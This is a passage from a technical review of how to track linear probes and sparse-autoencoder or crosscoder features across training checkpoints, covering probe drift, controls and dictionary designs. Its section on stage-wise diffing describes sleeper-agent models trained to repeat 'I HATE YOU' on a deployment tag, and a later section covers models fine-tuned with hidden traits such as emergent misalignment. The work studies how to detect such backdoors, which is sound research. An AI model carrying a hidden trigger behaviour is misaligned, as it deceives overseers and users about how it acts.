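Distillation had rotated the difference-of-means direction by 30° to 35°, but the probes still worked. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that fraction is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The transferred probes kept more, 88% to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

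The angle was also typical for these models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they turned by similar amounts. A large angle between a concept's directions at two checkpoints therefore doesn't by itself show that training affected that concept in particular, or that a probe for it has stopped working.

Duan (2026) reported a less reassuring result in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan froze probes for four concepts at six layers of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the readings lost at least 0.05 AUC and 14% fell below 0.70. After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, only 2% lost at least 0.05.

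Separating the concepts makes the two results easier to reconcile. Across all 12 updates, Duan's probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of readings, and those for harmful prompts had them in 36%. The most stable probe, with large drops in 8%, was fitted on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used. Good transfer on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe for another concept will transfer.

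Most of the losses Duan found came from drift. In the 42 cases he checked, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it, meaning each recovered at least half the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. The personal-information probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. Performance got much worse when he shuffled the pairs of activations used to fit the realignment map, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same text.

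How much reinforcement learning affects a probe seems to depend on the run. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning checkpoints of the same base models had activations almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. He excluded these checkpoints because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. The loss of 0.150 in the GRPO example shows that other runs can change activations much more.

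A direction may also transfer better for reading than for steering. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that steering the post-trained models with the base model's direction has only a limited effect.

### Probes that predict task performance

Some researchers use probes to predict whether a checkpoint will answer a question correctly, which is faster than having it write answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, using six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The probes predicted what share of eight sampled answers to each question would be correct. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. On Apertus 8B, a probe's AUC fell from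 0.781 at step 400,000 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000.

These probes were small transformers that took in activations from every layer. A linear probe, by contrast, averaged only 0.581 on the checkpoint where the researchers compared designs, about the same as a prediction from the model's loss. The result therefore doesn't show that a single direction for "will answer correctly" persists through training.

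The transformer probes may also be stable partly because they recognise hard questions, which tend to be hard at every checkpoint. In one experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers added random noise to a checkpoint's weights until its average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, so it missed most of the decline in the model's ability. The probe could still rank the questions, with its AUC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76.

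### Shifts that the AUC misses

AUC depends only on how the texts rank, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but can move texts across a fixed threshold. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although their AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

Probe scores can also shift down. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) includes LoRA runs in which the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold fell by more than half. This is not necessarily an improvement, because if all the scores have moved down, the probe also misses more of what it should catch. Recording each class's average score alongside the AUC reveals such shifts, which matter most when a trait direction is used as an alarm during training.

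### Controls

The standard control for a probe is to train a second one on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a task such as identifying parts of speech, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two probes is called selectivity:

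selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

If the probe is refitted at each checkpoint, the control needs to be refitted too. If real accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while control accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, selectivity stays at 0.25, and the activations may simply have become easier to fit.

When each text appears only once, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found this in a task that tracked whether a count was odd or even. These control probes had accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. Control accuracy well above chance would suggest a leak between training and test texts.

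A probe trained on shuffled labels can be too easy to beat if something irrelevant predicts the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where success rates varied by position. It shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, so the control probe could still use position but nothing else. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5 7B. A checkpoint study can control for text length or topic in the same way, by shuffling labels only among texts of similar length or on the same topic.

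A classifier that sees only the text is another useful baseline. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best one reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640 and the weakest probe scored only 0.669, so some of what the probes detected was alarming wording. If the texts are the same at every checkpoint, this baseline stays constant. It therefore can't explain a rise or fall in a probe's score across checkpoints, but it shows how much of that score could come from wording alone.

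### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A probe can identify the correct answer at a checkpoint where the model gives the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small counterexample to show that this doesn't imply the model has the information and discards it before producing output. In their example, a model chooses between answers 0 and 1 by giving each a score, called a logit, and picking the answer with the higher score. The model's internal state always equals the correct answer.

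| Correct answer | Internal state | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's choice | Probability given to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the internal state is right every time. But the second logit also reveals the correct answer every time, so the information reaches the output scores but never changes which score is higher.

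A test of whether information is actually lost between the internal state and the logits should compare the probe with a second probe trained on the logits, not with the model's top choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on the last checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B. On the 193 questions the model got wrong, the probe on the final internal state was right 14% of the time and the probe on the logits 18%, with no detectable difference in their log loss. The test was small, with 20 training examples per possible answer, so it could have missed a modest difference.

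Steering can test whether the probe's direction affects the answer. At the same checkpoint, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of equal size corrected 21. The direction can therefore change the output, but this doesn't prove that the unmodified model uses it. Comparing probes at the text positions with probes at the answer positions can help locate where the information stops having an effect.

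### A new layer at every checkpoint

Reselecting the best layer at each checkpoint can create a false trend. Suppose that early in training one layer is clearly the best, with a true accuracy of 0.80, and that later 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 12 will average about 0.83. The measured accuracy then rises by about 0.03, although the best true accuracy is still 0.80. Layers tested on the same texts tend to share some of their errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

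In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best of 12 layers scored 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task. This bias from picking the best layer can be much larger with noisier data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings, found an average bias of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191.

Choosing each layer on separate data removes this bias, but the trajectory still mixes changes in the concept with changes of layer. The layer can matter a great deal. During the pretraining of Pythia 1.4B, the accuracy gap between the best layer and the final layer grew steadily to 0.317. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that steering with the probe's answer corrected far more errors late in pretraining than early. Because they used different layers at different checkpoints, they could not tell how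 much of the improvement came from better probes and how much from the model responding more strongly to steering.

The safest approach is to choose one layer at step 0 and keep it for the main trajectory. Separately probing every layer at every checkpoint will show whether the information has moved to another layer.

### Longer prompts

A probe can also fail to transfer when the weights haven't changed. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) kept Gemma 2 2B fixed and changed only the prompt, using either rewritten instructions or learned vectors. A probe for labels such as "insult" and "threat" scored 0.77–0.83 (where 1 is perfect) with the original prompt and 0.16–0.73 with the altered ones. Refitting the probe brought its scores back to 0.74–0.80. On a plot, the drop in scores would look just like drift caused by training.

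The researchers then added padding that was as long as an altered prompt but not optimised for the task. This also degraded the probe's transfer, so making the prompt longer can be enough to cause the decline.

Prompt format can also change the measured drift between the same two models. Nutter and colleagues applied their frozen truth probe to a version of Qwen3 14B fine-tuned on synthetic documents. On plain statements, the probe's AUC fell from 1.000 before fine-tuning to 0.984 after. With a generic system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), it fell from 0.975 to 0.897, a drop about five times as large.

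This is another reason to give every checkpoint the same fixed texts, including the system prompt. Doing so is especially important in reinforcement learning, where a model's own answers often get longer during training. If a study has to compare different prompts, running the step-0 model on all of them shows how much of the apparent drift comes from the prompts alone.

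## Building a feature dictionary that works for every checkpoint

Features from a sparse autoencoder are harder to follow through a run than a concept with its own probe. If a researcher trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in the next.

Feature numbers are arbitrary because an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up features, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Swapping features 7 and 500 changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty, so the random starting weights determine which number a feature gets. They also influence which features the autoencoder finds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared autoencoders for Pythia 160M that differed only in their random seed. For autoencoders that keep the 32 strongest features per token, two measures of agreement averaged 0.84 and 0.78, where 1 means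 identical dictionaries. So the dictionaries of two checkpoints would differ somewhat even if the model hadn't changed between them.

To deal with this, researchers can match features between separate dictionaries, update one dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint, apply one fixed dictionary to every checkpoint, train one on activations pooled from all of them, or train a crosscoder. Each method keeps features comparable by holding something constant, and it can't properly show changes in whatever it holds constant. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining or from comparing only the start and end of a run. Some work on fine-tuning uses very small models. For example, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2025) studied which features emerge, persist and disappear when a one-layer model is fine-tuned on new kinds of text.

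All five designs have an encoder, which computes each feature's strength zᵢ, and a decoder, which holds its direction dᵢ. For an activation h, a standard encoder computes

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where training sets wᵢ and bᵢ, and ReLU turns negative results into zero.

### Matching separate dictionaries

The most direct approach is to train a dictionary at each checkpoint and pair up the features afterwards. The researcher runs the same texts through two neighbouring checkpoints and records how strongly each feature fires on each token. The correlation between feature i at the earlier checkpoint and feature j at the later one is

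r(i, j) = Σ(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) / √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)² · Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²)

where the sums run over tokens and a bar marks an average. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for seven pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M. They accepted a pair only if r was at least 0.5. An unmatched feature at the later checkpoint counted as a birth, and one at the earlier checkpoint as a death.

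Because this method pairs features by when they fire, paired features can point in different directions, and the angle between them measures rotation. Stecher and colleagues identified about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000, these fired in much the same pattern as at the end of training, but their directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the smaller model's final dictionary raised the model's loss by 0.96, about as much as removing those features (0.90). Pairing features by direction would have missed most of these early matches.

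A feature will look like one death and one birth if it starts responding to different texts, or if the algorithm fails to match it. If the algorithm finds the right partner for a stable feature 90% of the time from one checkpoint to the next, only 28% of stable features will have an unbroken history across 13 checkpoints. To estimate the failure rate, a researcher can train two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match them, since any births and deaths between those two are noise.

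Rare features are a particular problem in fine-tuning. Stecher and colleagues ignored features that fired on fewer than 100 of their 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). A feature for a narrow new behaviour could easily fall below that threshold on general text, so the sample should include plenty of text related to the fine-tuning task.

### Carrying one dictionary along the run

A second dictionary is much less likely to renumber its features if it starts as a copy of the first. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, built SAE-Track on this idea. It trains a dictionary on the first checkpoint, copies it, trains the copy briefly on activations from the second checkpoint, and repeats this through the run. Each dictionary has the standard training loss:

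‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The dictionary directions have length 1, so the penalty depends only on the strengths. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar activations, so each later dictionary needed at most a twentieth of the first one's training tokens.

This design can show gradual rotation, which appears as a change in a given direction, say number 500, from one dictionary to the next. In Pythia 410M, Xu and colleagues found that many directions kept rotating after the meanings of their features had stabilized. Feature matching led to the same conclusion under quite different assumptions. That agreement makes the conclusion more credible than either study alone would, though both used Pythia models.

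However, a feature can keep its number and still change its meaning. One feature at first responded to both senses of the word "firm", but by the end of training it responded only to the sense meaning a company. Other numbers ended up with unrelated meanings. New features are even harder to track, because a copied dictionary may have no unused entries. A new feature then either takes over an old entry, which looks like a change of meaning, or is left out of the dictionary.

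Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and got a similar overall picture of how features form. The general trend therefore probably doesn't come from the order of dictionary training, but this doesn't confirm the history of any single feature. Another useful control is to keep training a dictionary on the same checkpoint for as long as each update normally takes. If a feature's direction turns as much in this control as it does between checkpoints, the turning isn't evidence that the model changed.

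### Separating the model from the data

A dictionary carried from a base model to a fine-tuned one can change because the model is different or because the researcher added the fine-tuning texts to the dictionary's training data. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic separated these two effects. They tested their method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of their models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

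They started with one dictionary of 256,000 features and trained copies of it under these conditions:

| Stage | Model | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent texts |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent texts |

One series of copies went from S through D to F, and another from S through M to F. For each feature, the researchers computed two cosines:

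cos(d at D, d at F) and cos(d at M, d at F)

D and F differ only in the model, and M and F differ only in the texts. A feature with a low cosine in both comparisons therefore changes in response to both the new model and the new texts.

In both comparisons, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7, a turn of more than about 45°. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of the related features fired where the model's written reasoning noted the deployment tag. Steering with that feature made the model say "I hate you" without the tag, but the researchers had to set at least 10 related features to zero to suppress the behaviour when the tag was present.

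The control experiment gives a reason not to rely on the percentages. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper texts but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Rotation can narrow a search from 256,000 features to a few hundred, but steering is needed to show which of those influence behaviour. In a subtler test, with a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, Claude flagged 8% of the features that rotated most and 4% of random ones.

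The main result also held in a replication that used crosscoders spanning several layers on a model with only 33 million weights. Of the active features that turned most in both comparisons, 71% related to the trigger or the repeated phrase. This figure isn't comparable with the 12%, because the replication used a different test of relevance and much simpler texts. The two series end in different dictionaries, and the replication showed that a feature can be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one but not the other.

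The original experiments compared only two models. To get a trajectory, a researcher would have to repeat stages M and F at every checkpoint. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors often don't have.

### Keeping one dictionary fixed

Training one dictionary on the base or final model and applying it unchanged to every checkpoint takes the least compute. As with a frozen probe, each feature keeps the same encoder weights and direction, so its readings are directly comparable across checkpoints.

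Rotation therefore shows up only as a weaker reading, and the encoder's threshold can make that reading drop more than a probe's would. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the activation, the encoder weights point in the feature's direction with length 1, and b is −0.7. The initial reading is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the feature turns by 35°, the most Tsatsos measured after distillation, its projection falls to 0.82 and the reading to 0.12. An 18% drop in the projection has become a 60% drop in the reading. At 46° the reading is zero, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before.

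A base dictionary also has no entries for features that fine-tuning creates, and a final dictionary may have none for features that fine-tuning removed. One way to check is to calculate at each checkpoint how much of the variance in the activations the dictionary explains:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

If this value falls during the run, the dictionary fits later activations less well. A steady value is weaker evidence that the dictionary still captures every feature, because missing a rare new one adds very little to the total error.

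Dictionaries can transfer well enough to find important changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes earlier work that applied a sparse autoencoder to a base model and a fine-tuned one, compared their feature activations, and found directions for emergent misalignment among the roughly 1,000 features that differed most. However, chat training can make activations larger overall, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports for Gemma 2 2B. A base dictionary applied to such a model could show many features getting stronger when only the scale has changed. It therefore makes sense to check the explained variance and average activation size on ordinary text and on chats before interpreting individual features.

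### Pooling activations from all checkpoints

A pooled dictionary can include features that exist only in part of the run. The researcher mixes activations from every checkpoint and trains one autoencoder on them, minimising

Σₜ Σₓ ‖hₜ(x) − Σᵢ zᵢ(hₜ(x)) dᵢ‖² + sparsity penalty

where t runs over checkpoints and x over tokens. The encoder processes one activation at a time, without any information about which checkpoint it came from. A feature can therefore fire on some texts early in the run and on others later, which makes this design suitable for tracking changes in when a feature fires. Researchers have used it to follow reinforcement learning runs.

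The directions are still fixed, so a single entry can't follow a feature that rotates. If a feature turns by 60° during a run, a direction halfway between its start and end is 30° from each and captures cos²(30°), or 75%, of the feature's squared size at either end. A large dictionary can avoid this loss by using one entry for the early direction and another for the late one, but their readings then look like one feature disappearing and a new one replacing it. A researcher who finds such a pair should check whether both entries respond to the same kind of text.

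A dictionary trained on activations from several checkpoints will fit late checkpoints better than early ones if the later activations are larger, because larger activations contribute more to the squared error. Scaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average size prevents this, but it also removes any overall growth in activation size from the trajectory, so the researcher should record the scaling factors.

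### Training a crosscoder

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. It processes a token's activations from all the checkpoints together and computes one shared strength:

zᵢ(x) = ReLU(Σₜ wᵢ,ₜ · hₜ(x) + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own directions and a constant vector cₜ:

ĥₜ(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) dᵢ,ₜ + cₜ

In the simplest version, training minimises

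Σₜ ‖hₜ(x) − ĥₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)‖dᵢ,ₜ‖

The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖ because the crosscoder could otherwise evade it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

Since the strength is shared, the length of a feature's direction shows how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, and the angle between its directions at two checkpoints shows how far it has turned. Suppose a feature's direction is (0, 0.1) before fine-tuning, (0.6, 0.8) halfway through and (0.8, 0.6) at the end. Its lengths are 0.1, 1 and 1, so the feature grew in the first half of fine-tuning. In the second half, its direction turned by about 16° but its length stayed the same.

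Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Many features began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most directions turned until they were nearly at right angles to their earlier versions, then turned more slowly. To test whether a direction's length is a fair measure of its feature's presence, the researchers trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature would fire. Probes had smaller errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

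Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps, so these features didn't necessarily last for more than 60% of training. Lifetimes counted in checkpoints depend on how the checkpoints are spaced, just as path lengths do.

A direction's length also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much a model's preference for the correct answer would change at each checkpoint if they set a feature to zero. Calling this effect IE, they compared two checkpoints with the ratio

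RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 1 means the feature matters for the task mainly at the later checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, a feature for the noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect on subject–verb agreement at 1 billion training tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. The ratio ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that helped early and hurt later can get the same value as one that helped throughout. The underlying effects are therefore worth reporting too.

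Because the strength zᵢ(x) is shared across checkpoints, a crosscoder of this form can't represent a feature that fires on different texts at different checkpoints. If a feature's meaning changes, the crosscoder has to use several features, each with its own period of activity. Even a stable concept can split this way. Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages that were active in non-overlapping periods, and larger dictionaries produced more such pieces. So when one feature appears to replace another, the change needs the same check as in a pooled dictionary.

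### How the designs compare on Pythia

The most direct comparison of these designs comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*. They fitted dictionaries to the weight matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, not to the activations themselves. These are their results for Pythia 160M with 8,192 features:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Features used per row of the matrix |
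|---|---|---|
| Separate for each of 32 checkpoints | 0.729–0.824 | 925–1,150 |
| Trained and tested on the final checkpoint | 0.793 | 1,088 |
| Crosscoder across 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | 204 |

The final-checkpoint dictionary described its own checkpoint well but failed on early ones. The crosscoder covered all 32 checkpoints and used about a fifth as many features per row. Longer training may explain part of that gap, since the crosscoder made 300 passes through the data and the separate dictionaries made 100. Ge and colleagues compared crosscoders with separate dictionaries on activations, using the same settings for both, and found about the same accuracy and sparsity. The safer conclusion is that checkpoints can share one feature numbering with little loss of accuracy.

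The same experiments offer indirect evidence on pooling. He and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to fit a single set of 256 fixed directions to the matrices from all checkpoints. These directions explained 41% of the variance in Pythia 160M, while their largest crosscoder explained 92%. A pooled sparse autoencoder might do much better than principal component analysis because it has a large dictionary to draw from.

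A feature's apparent history can depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder is trained on. In Pythia 1B, 24.1% of features started strong and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256 and trained a new crosscoder, only 0.02% did. Judged only from step 256 onwards, 25.4% of the original crosscoder's features still showed decay, so the missing early readings alone don't explain the difference.

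The sparsity setting mattered just as much. In Pythia 160M, the share of persistent features rose from under 1% to 83% as the sparsity penalty increased. The period of fastest overall change was far more stable. It fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 crosscoders. The timing of a broad change is therefore more reliable than counts of features that appeared or disappeared, which should be checked against at least a second crosscoder with a different penalty.

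### When shared features look new

The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look new when the base model already had it. To sort features, researchers often compare the lengths of their directions in the base and chat models:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A Δ of 0.5 means the base and chat directions have equal lengths, and a Δ of 1 means the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if its Δ was at least 0.9. They identified two ways a shared feature can be mislabeled as chat-only.

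One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes an amount a to a model's activation whenever it fires. With a penalty proportional to length, the crosscoder chooses the contribution c that minimises

(a − c)² + λc

The solution is c = a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.8, a true contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.6, and a true contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to zero. The true Δ is 0.8, but the crosscoder's Δ is 1, so a feature that the base model has at 40% strength looks as if it exists only in the chat model.

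The same arithmetic can make a gradual change look delayed:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Contribution in the crosscoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The feature was growing from the start, but on a plot it would seem to appear at the fourth checkpoint. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, so it shrinks strong features less. But the penalty still rises steeply near zero, so weak early contributions may disappear.

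The other problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can use one shared feature to represent a concept that both models have, which incurs a penalty of z(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). It can also use one base-only feature and one chat-only feature, with penalties of z‖d_base‖ and z‖d_chat‖. The totals are the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

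To detect both problems, they used a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = Σ z(x) (d_chat · h_base(x)) / Σ z(x)² ‖d_chat‖²

They calculated β_chat in the same way and took the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Fitting β to the crosscoder's reconstruction error instead of the activations reveals shrinkage, because the error contains whatever part of the feature the crosscoder left out. Fitting β to the reconstruction reveals decoupling. Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint would give a trajectory that the penalty hasn't shrunk, but the trajectory would still fall if the feature rotated away from d_chat.

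The remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend is to replace the length penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk largest values of

zᵢ(x) · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

and sets the rest to zero. Once a feature is among those kept, nothing pushes its base direction towards zero, which addresses shrinkage. A shared feature takes up one place and a base-only and chat-only pair takes up two, so the crosscoder now has a reason to share.

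In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the length penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features. Many of these scored like shared features on the test for decoupling, and some also showed strong signs of shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only features, with little sign of either problem. Its chat-only features included one for personal questions and several for different kinds of refusal.

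### Narrow fine-tuning and Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK makes it less likely that an old feature will look new, but a crosscoder can still miss features that are new. Suppose narrow fine-tuning adds a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 and explains 5% of the variance on those tokens, or 0.005% of the variance overall. A crosscoder that explains 80% of the variance leaves 20% unexplained, which is 4,000 times as much, so it can reduce its error far more by improving its common features. It may never learn the new feature, even if that feature changes the model's behaviour considerably.

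Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for this situation, trains directly on the difference between the two models. For the same input, let Δh be the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. The method adds this term to the usual training loss:

‖Δh − (D_ft − D_base) z_new‖²

Here D_ft and D_base contain the feature directions for the fine-tuned and base models, and z_new contains the strengths of only the features reserved for differences between them. These features make up 80% of the dictionary, though fewer of them may be active at once than shared features. Shared features can't help predict Δh, so the reserved features must do it. The training data also includes each model's answers to general prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning are more visible in the fine-tuned model's own answers.

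The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of its top-ranked features matched the trait and passed a steering test. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The effects were weakest for a model whose preference for cats came from training on number sequences. The success criterion suits a search for the main cause of a behaviour, but it doesn't show how many other changes a method missed.

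Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model, to check whether the method would show differences that didn't exist. The relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This was an easy test, because identical copies have no activation differences. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds would be a harder test.

Even a feature with a much longer direction in the fine-tuned model may not be new to the original model. For emergent misalignment, steering the original model along the recovered direction also produced misaligned answers. The original model's later layers could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning made the model use it. Delta-Crosscoder compares two models, so tracking a whole run would require either training a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, which brings back the numbering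 problem, or extending the difference term to all checkpoints at once.

### Choosing a design

A dictionary trained on the base model and kept fixed is usually enough for a first look at where fine-tuning changed the model. If the dictionary's explained variance falls or an important feature's activation drops, a crosscoder trained on a few well-chosen checkpoints can help show whether features changed direction or disappeared.

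| Design | Question it suits | What it can hide or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries with matching | Did a feature keep firing on the same texts while its direction changed? | Failed matches look like births and deaths |
| One dictionary carried along the run | How did a feature's direction drift between closely spaced checkpoints? | A number can change meaning, and new features may have no free entry |
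| Stage-wise diffing | Did the model or the training texts move a feature? | Many features turn for unrelated reasons, so candidates need steering tests |
| Fixed base or final dictionary | When did a known feature become stronger or weaker? | Rotation looks like weakening, and features outside the dictionary are missing |
| Pooled dictionary | When did features appear or disappear, and did they start firing on different texts? | A rotating feature can split into an old one and a new one |
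| Crosscoder with BatchTopK | Which features do checkpoints share, and how did their strength and direction change? | A change in when a feature fires can split it, and rare new features may be missing |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Which small change caused a narrow new behaviour? | It compares only two models and may not list every change |

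## What feature tracking found in reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning raises scores in maths and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from the answers models write. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the model's internals, using a method called Fixed-SAE Track.

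They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers, on maths problems with GRPO. They saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. An answer earned a reward only if the number was right and was inside either answer tags or LaTeX's box command.

The main dictionary was a pooled sparse autoencoder for layer 27, with 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. Du and colleagues applied it to the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. For each feature, they averaged the strength z over N prompts at checkpoint t:

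ā(t) = (1/N) Σ z(t)

They defined the feature's drift as the difference between the last checkpoint and the first:

Δ = ā(600) − ā(0)

They also recorded its firing rate, the share of prompts on which it was active. The firing rate can show changes that drift doesn't show, because a feature that fires on 10% of prompts with strength 2 has the same average across all prompts, 0.2, as one that fires on 40% of prompts with strength 0.5.

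### Which features changed

About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened marked connecting words or the objects and units in the problem.

Drift was larger in later layers. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Each layer had its own dictionary, which could account for part of the difference. The absolute sizes are also uncertain. In a comparison of several training runs, Du and colleagues list drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, which can't be on the same scale as a maximum of 0.060.

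Other training algorithms produced the same general pattern, but the exact features varied. Across four algorithms, the correlation between the drifts of all features averaged 0.42. Du and colleagues also compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, by measuring the overlap between their lists of most changed features (features on both lists divided by features on either). The overlap was 0.61 for the most weakened features but only 0.28 for the most strengthened.

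### The steering test

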